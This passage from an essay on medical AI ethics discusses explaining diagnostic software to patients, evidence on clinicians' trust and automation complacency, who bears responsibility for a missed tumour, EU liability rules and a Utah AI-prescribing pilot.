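Ursin and colleagues argue that only disclosure is always obligatory, because a doctor who passed off the result as purely human judgement would be deceiving the patient. How much more the doctor should explain depends on what the patient wants to know and what is at stake. The doctor should offer more when a treatment is invasive, hard to reverse or likely to reduce the patient's quality of life. They think the lowest level is appropriate for software that estimates someone's age from an X-ray, and the highest for software that diagnoses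 lung cancer when the result points to surgery or chemotherapy.

Here they disagree with Schleidgen, since the highest level means explaining to the patient why the system gave its result. But Schleidgen seems right that a patient can consent without an explanation of the software when an independent test comes before the irreversible step. Our patient is deciding about a biopsy. If she later needs surgery, the main reason will be what a pathologist found in the tissue, and the software's rating will matter much less. The case for explaining is stronger where no such test exists, for instance if software predicts that chemotherapy will fail and the doctor proposes to withhold it.

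Ursin and colleagues also list what patients need to know to contest a diagnosis, including what kind of data the system was trained on, how developers tested it and how much of the decision the software made. If the system was trained almost entirely on men's scans, the woman has a good reason to ask for a second opinion. The doctor can give her this information without knowing how the system reached its diagnosis, provided the manufacturer has disclosed it. Schleidgen mentions unfair results as a problem but does not say whether patients should hear about them.

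The law may require more explainability than ethics does. According to Freyer and colleagues (2024), the European Union's AI Act requires medical decision support systems either to be explainable in themselves or to use methods that explain their results afterwards. They add that there is still no agreement on this requirement in the ethical debate.

### Do explanations make trust more accurate?

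Both arguments Schleidgen considers are about patients, but researchers have mostly studied clinicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 publications and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could increase or decrease trust depending on how complex and coherent they were. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten.

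The studies also measured different things. One asked 13 physicians to rate their confidence on a six-point scale and found that explainability had no effect. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan about whether they intended to use AI and found that explainability increased that intention. The review covers work up to March 2023, and later work has not settled the question. *A Double-Edged Sword*, a dissertation with three empirical studies, concludes that explanations can increase trust and understanding but that their effect is not straightforward. *Linking Explainability, Trust, and Use* (2026) offers only an initial conceptual model of how explainability leads clinicians to trust and use a system.

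If an explanation makes doctors more willing to trust every result, it will help when the system is right and do harm when it is wrong. To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers have to give clinicians both good and bad advice and see whether explanations help them tell the two apart. Asking clinicians how confident they feel, whether they would use the system or how much they like an explanation cannot show this. Ursin and colleagues describe a system that explained its readings of hip X-rays. Physicians rated its heat maps at 4.4 out of 10, its written reports at 7.0 and the two together at 8.8, but these ratings don't measure whether the physicians would have caught a mistake.

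In their 2025 consensus study, Starke and colleagues make warranted trust the goal. They convened 18 experts, mostly from Europe, from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and social science. After a three-day workshop in Lausanne in 2022, small groups wrote up five cases, which the whole panel then compared and revised. Jongsma led the work on the chest X-ray software. The panel agreed that people should promote only warranted trust, and that hospitals and companies should focus on using these tools in a trustworthy way. Marketing can easily raise trust without making a system better.

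For the panel, trusting an AI system means giving it discretionary power over a particular task. This is less than trust in the demanding sense, although the panel also speaks of vulnerability to betrayal. The organisers recruited people who already worked on trust in medical AI, so the group was likely to find the notion useful. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, 2025), based on a workshop with 14 academic experts, comes closer to the distinction between trust and reliance. It concludes that people judge tools by their reliability and credibility, while trust ultimately rests on human relationships.

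Starke's panel included no patients, which is a serious gap in evidence about what earns their trust. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included its reliability, proper training for doctors and keeping doctors involved. These findings partly support Schleidgen's emphasis on the doctor, but they do not show that the doctor must be able to explain the software.

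### When the system is better than the doctor

A reason-giver can rely less on his own judgement to check a system's answer if the system is usually right where he is wrong. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

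Park's Korean news report *Better than a doctor* (2026) gives the number of hard cases as 304 and notes an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams, not generalists, would handle such cases in a real hospital. Still, many patients see a generalist first, and the gap between the generalists and the system is very large. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study also did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study of real patients with a hospital in Boston.

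Suppose the woman's biopsy finds no cancer, her cough gets worse, and a system like this diagnoses a rare disease that her doctor has never seen. He can truthfully tell her that the system is right about such cases far more often than he is, which is a good reason to rely on its diagnosis. Similarly, a family doctor who sends a patient to a cardiologist may be unable to check the cardiologist's conclusions, but he can vouch for her training and record. Unlike the system, the cardiologist can also answer for her advice, so the patient can trust her and not merely rely on her.

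The system's accuracy also gives the doctor a reason to be modest about his own opinion. If he overruled the system whenever he disagreed with it, he would be right 36% of the time instead of 83% on cases like those in the study. But the system was wrong in about one hard case in six. He would do better than always deferring to it only if he could recognise some of those cases, and this may be the best argument for making systems explainable to doctors.

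MAI-DxO may lend itself to this better than software that only rates a shadow. Park describes several simulated doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and check them before the system settles on an answer. The written debate, like a heat map, may not accurately show what produced the answer. But if the record shows that the system ruled out tuberculosis because of a negative test, and the doctor knows that the laboratory mixed up two samples that week, he can order the test again and tell the woman why.

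## A missed tumour: who is responsible?

Suppose a woman of 56 goes for a routine mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer. The hospital's software marks her scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and she gets a letter telling her there is no sign of cancer. A year later she finds a lump. Another radiologist looks at the old scan and sees a faint distortion where the tumour now is.

This case is invented, but similar ones happen to real patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers found after a negative screening mammogram, typically about eight months later. All the patients had had breast surgery or had a marker clip in the breast from a biopsy. The AI tool marked the correct location on the earlier mammogram in only three of the 18 cases.

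### Passivity, complacency and fatigue

In his 2023 abstract, Schleidgen lists three "workflow disruptions" that other researchers have documented among doctors who use diagnostic software:

- **Decision-making passivity:** doctors adopt the software's diagnosis without reviewing it.
- **Automation complacency:** doctors do not verify the software's diagnosis when it matches their own.
- **Alert fatigue:** doctors do not take the software's warnings of possible disease seriously.

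He thinks these habits may make systematic misdiagnosis more likely, but he does not discuss who is to blame for them.

If the radiologist saw the word "clear" and signed, she was passive. If she looked at the scan, noticed nothing unusual and stopped searching because the software had found nothing either, she was complacent. The hospital's records might look the same either way. It would have been alert fatigue if the software had marked the distortion and she had dismissed the mark as another false alarm, but in this case the software gave no warning. A hospital cannot solve the whole problem by telling its doctors to trust the software less, since that might cure passivity but make alert fatigue worse.

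Complacency is the hardest of these habits to criticise, because agreement between the radiologist and the software is normally evidence that they are right. If each missed 15% of cancers, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 2%. But their mistakes are not independent if the software's result affects how hard she looks, or if the same tumours are difficult for both. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when trainee radiologists changed their confidence but not their rating of the scan, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. The article suggests this may be "passive reassurance".

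### How often doctors follow a wrong result

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a radiologist reads a mammogram after AI. The researchers used scans from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Either commercial software or one of five radiologists marked suspicious spots, and four other radiologists then confirmed, dismissed or added to the marks. In only half of the cases, the researchers told these second readers whether the software or a radiologist had read the scan first.

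The first reader missed a cancer in 52 of the 1,760 double readings, and the second reader missed it too in 32 of those. When the first reader had found the cancer, the second reader overlooked or dismissed it in only 13 of 316 readings. These figures combine human and AI first readers, and some of the 32 tumours may have been too faint for anyone to see. Even so, a second reading protected patients much less than it would have if the two readers' mistakes had been independent.

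The radiologists were more sceptical of the software than of their colleagues. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, and they corrected more errors when they knew who had read the scan first (19.1% against 13.6%). But this was mainly because they caught the AI's false alarms, and catching those would not have helped our patient. The study also suggests why alert fatigue develops so easily. Of the 420 spots the AI marked, 304 were false positives, even though the researchers had deliberately included far more cancers than a screening clinic would see.

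*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No real software was involved, so the results do not carry over directly to a clinic, but they make it hard to believe that only careless doctors are misled by wrong suggestions.

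Following the software may still be a sensible general policy for a doctor, even though it can harm a particular patient. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality, but with its help their score for telling normal from abnormal scans rose from 68.9% to 90.0%.

### Where responsibility cannot lie

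The software helped cause the harm. If it had marked the distortion, the radiologist would probably have looked again, and the woman might have started treatment a year earlier. But blaming someone presupposes moral expectations, which Schleidgen and Friedrich think we may not have of robots. If the same is true of diagnostic software, which is even less of a partner than a robot is, nobody can rightly blame it.

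This shows where responsibility cannot lie, but not how the radiologist, the hospital and the developer share it, or whether any of them is to blame. None of Schleidgen's three texts offers a theory of responsibility gaps. To find out whether the woman's case is such a gap, we have to ask what each party knew and controlled.

### Does a gap remain?

The radiologist had the scan in front of her, and she should have known that the software misses some cancers. If she signed without looking, she is to blame, however accurate the software usually is. If she looked and saw nothing, whether she is to blame depends on whether a careful radiologist would have seen the distortion. The colleague who found it a year later knew where to look, so the distortion may seem more obvious now than it was then. If the word "clear" made her look less closely without her noticing, she is less to blame than if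 she had decided not to bother.

The hospital chose the software and decided whether radiologists see the result before or after they read the scan, and how much time they have. Brandt, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *KI in der bildgebenden Diagnostik verantwortet vertrauen* ("Trusting AI responsibly in diagnostic imaging"), report interviews with ten radiologists and pathologists in Germany. One described days with as many as 200 chest X-rays per person, about 180 of them normal, and wished that AI would remove 150 of the normal ones. If our radiologist had a workload like that, the hospital could not fairly blame her for hurrying, because it decided how much time she had.

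The hospital could have known roughly how often such software misses a tumour, even though it could not have known that it would miss this one. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* estimates the effect of letting AI clear mammograms by itself. The 85,220 scans that the AI would have cleared included 223 cancers, or about one in every 380 scans. Radiologists had also missed 82 of these cancers.

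The developer chose the training scans, the tests and the threshold at which the software marks a spot. It should know in which patients the software performs badly, and it decides what to tell hospitals about this. But the developer is a group of people. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm: the system itself, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms. Each may have known only a small part of what mattered. That makes blame hard to divide, but a firm can still be at fault for failing to bring its employees' knowledge together.

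Now suppose that everyone did their job well: the developer tested the software and published its miss rate, the hospital gave its staff enough time, and the radiologist read the scan carefully. If the radiologist would have missed the tumour without the software too, the software made no difference, and the woman has suffered from the ordinary limits of medicine. If the radiologist would have found it alone, the software's reassurance contributed to the miss. The hospital accepted some misses of this kind in return for catching other cancers, so it owes the woman an explanation of why that trade-off was reasonable, even if it does not deserve blame.

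A gap in blame is therefore possible without a gap in accountability. Both gaps would occur only if the software failed in a way that no reasonable test could have revealed, such as the "strange errors" that Rathkopf and Heinrichs discuss. Even then the gaps are likely to be temporary, because once the hospital and the developer know about the error, they are responsible for what they do about the next patient.

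### Sharing responsibility with machines

Some philosophers would give the machine a share of the responsibility. On one version of this view, responsibility should depend partly on abilities. An adult bears more responsibility than a child for what they do together, because the adult can foresee more and has more chances to intervene. So if a machine handles more data than the person working with it, and that person cannot predict what it will do, perhaps the machine should bear more responsibility and the person less.

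The same view classes the radiologist's software as a tool, because it only gives advice and she makes the final decision, though the two may seem to fit the description above. The software can be a cause of the outcome, but no more than that. It is also unclear what would follow from holding a more independent machine responsible, since nobody can punish it. Insuring the machine might provide compensation, but a person or a firm would have to pay the premiums.

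Fritz and colleagues think that only people can be moral agents. They criticise Luciano Floridi for holding that an artificial system can be a moral agent without being morally responsible. In his view, such a system has no intentions that could be judged, but people can hold it "accountable" by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Fritz and colleagues reply that avalanches and rabid dogs also do harm, and nobody calls them moral agents. The hospital can withdraw faulty software without calling it a moral agent. Fritz and colleagues also worry that the label will excuse the people responsible too early.

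Fritz and colleagues are more sympathetic to the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who distinguishes what users want, what designers build and what the machine causes. In our case, the hospital wants to get through its scans faster, the developer builds software to do that, and the software's result influences the diagnosis. In Johnson's view, only the people act intentionally, so only they can be responsible, but working out how much responsibility each has requires examining what the software did. Fritz and colleagues accept nearly all of this and object only to her calling machines "agents". They reach the same conclusion about machines as Schleidgen and Friedrich, but their argument depends on intention and freedom rather than on mutual understanding.

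Brandt and colleagues focus more on how a doctor can take responsibility for a result she cannot fully explain. Their interviewees thought they remained fully responsible for their own part of a diagnosis and had to be able to check the AI's results. The researchers suggest that a doctor might not have to check every result if she has tested the system on the task and keeps re-evaluating it. They compare this to delegating work to an employee with a few exceptional talents, and think responsibility gaps would be no more common than when people delegate to each other.

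The comparison is helpful but incomplete. If a radiologist delegates a measurement to a competent assistant who then makes a careless mistake, the assistant can take some of the blame. If she delegates it to software, that share of the blame goes to somebody else or disappears. Brandt and colleagues recognise that software cannot take responsibility, and point out that an X-ray machine cannot either.

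This is one reason they want developers to have limited product liability. One interviewee compared software to a catheter that breaks off inside a patient even though the doctor did everything right, a case where the manufacturer may have to pay. Brandt and colleagues say that for software, someone would first have to define which tasks the developer is responsible for. Systems that keep learning would also need to be reapproved periodically, because after some months they may differ considerably from the product the authorities approved. The interviewees could imagine developers taking responsibility for counting and measuring but not for a whole diagnosis, and marking a mammogram as clear comes close to that.

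### Duties for doctors, developers and hospitals

Schleidgen states few duties outright, but others follow fairly naturally from the habits he describes.

| Who | Duty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Be able to give patients reasons for using the software | Schleidgen |
| Doctor | Read the scan before seeing the software's result | Inferred from automation complacency |
| Doctor | Record the reason for dismissing a warning | Inferred from alert fatigue |
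| Developer | Make the software explainable to doctors | Schleidgen's requirement; assigning it to developers is an inference |
| Developer | Not encourage people to think that the software understands them | Inferred from Schleidgen and Friedrich's warning about robots |
| Developer | Publish how often the software misses disease, and in which patients | Inferred from the test for a gap |
| Hospital | Allow enough time for checking, and keep testing the software on its own patients | Inferred, with support from Brandt and colleagues |

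These duties take up some of the time the software was meant to save, for example when a radiologist always reads the scan first. A hospital may reasonably decide that some tasks do not need this first reading. One of Brandt and colleagues' interviewees no longer repeats the software's measurements of bones and angles, which seems fine if the hospital has tested them.

Explainability alone will not be enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong results more, and that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. A developer might therefore do more good by showing the woman's previous mammogram beside the new one than by adding a paragraph about why the software classified the scan as clear.

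### What European law requires

Legal liability is changing faster than the philosophy. The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for financial losses.

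The directive treats software as a product, but applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so it would not cover software already in use when the woman had her scan. Even liability without fault requires a defect. If the developer had disclosed that the software misses some cancers, a court might not consider it defective just because it missed hers.

The EU also considered a separate directive on liability for AI, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in late October Parliament was still divided over whether to bring such rules back.

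The EU's AI Act deals with prevention by requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and overriding them. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 without changing the duty of human oversight. The later date probably applies to most diagnostic software, which the law treats as a medical device. But our radiologist could already override the software, and a law requiring that she have this power and know about over-reliance cannot ensure that she spends longer on the scan.

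### Prescribing with less and less oversight

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, under a plan that reduces doctors' oversight in three stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the state has also begun pilots for repeat prescriptions and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

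In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription, and if she approves them all without reading them, she is to blame for her passivity. In the second, she may discover a mistake only after the patient has used the cream. In the third, no doctor sees most of the prescriptions, so it would be unfair to blame her for a bad one outside the sample she checks. Responsibility then lies mainly with the company and the state officials who decided that this much checking was enough. The scheme resembles Brandt and colleagues' proposal to test the system rather than every result, but they were discussing software that advises doctors and excluded systems that diagnose by themselves.

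Whether 500 patients are enough depends on what can go wrong. If reviewers find no serious error among them, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, by the usual rule of thumb. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which mostly do limited harm, but it would not be for mammograms. If one in every 380 cleared scans hides a cancer, there is about a one in four chance that a hospital's trial of 500 cleared scans would contain no missed cancers. If it did contain any, the hospital might not learn of them until the women came back months later.
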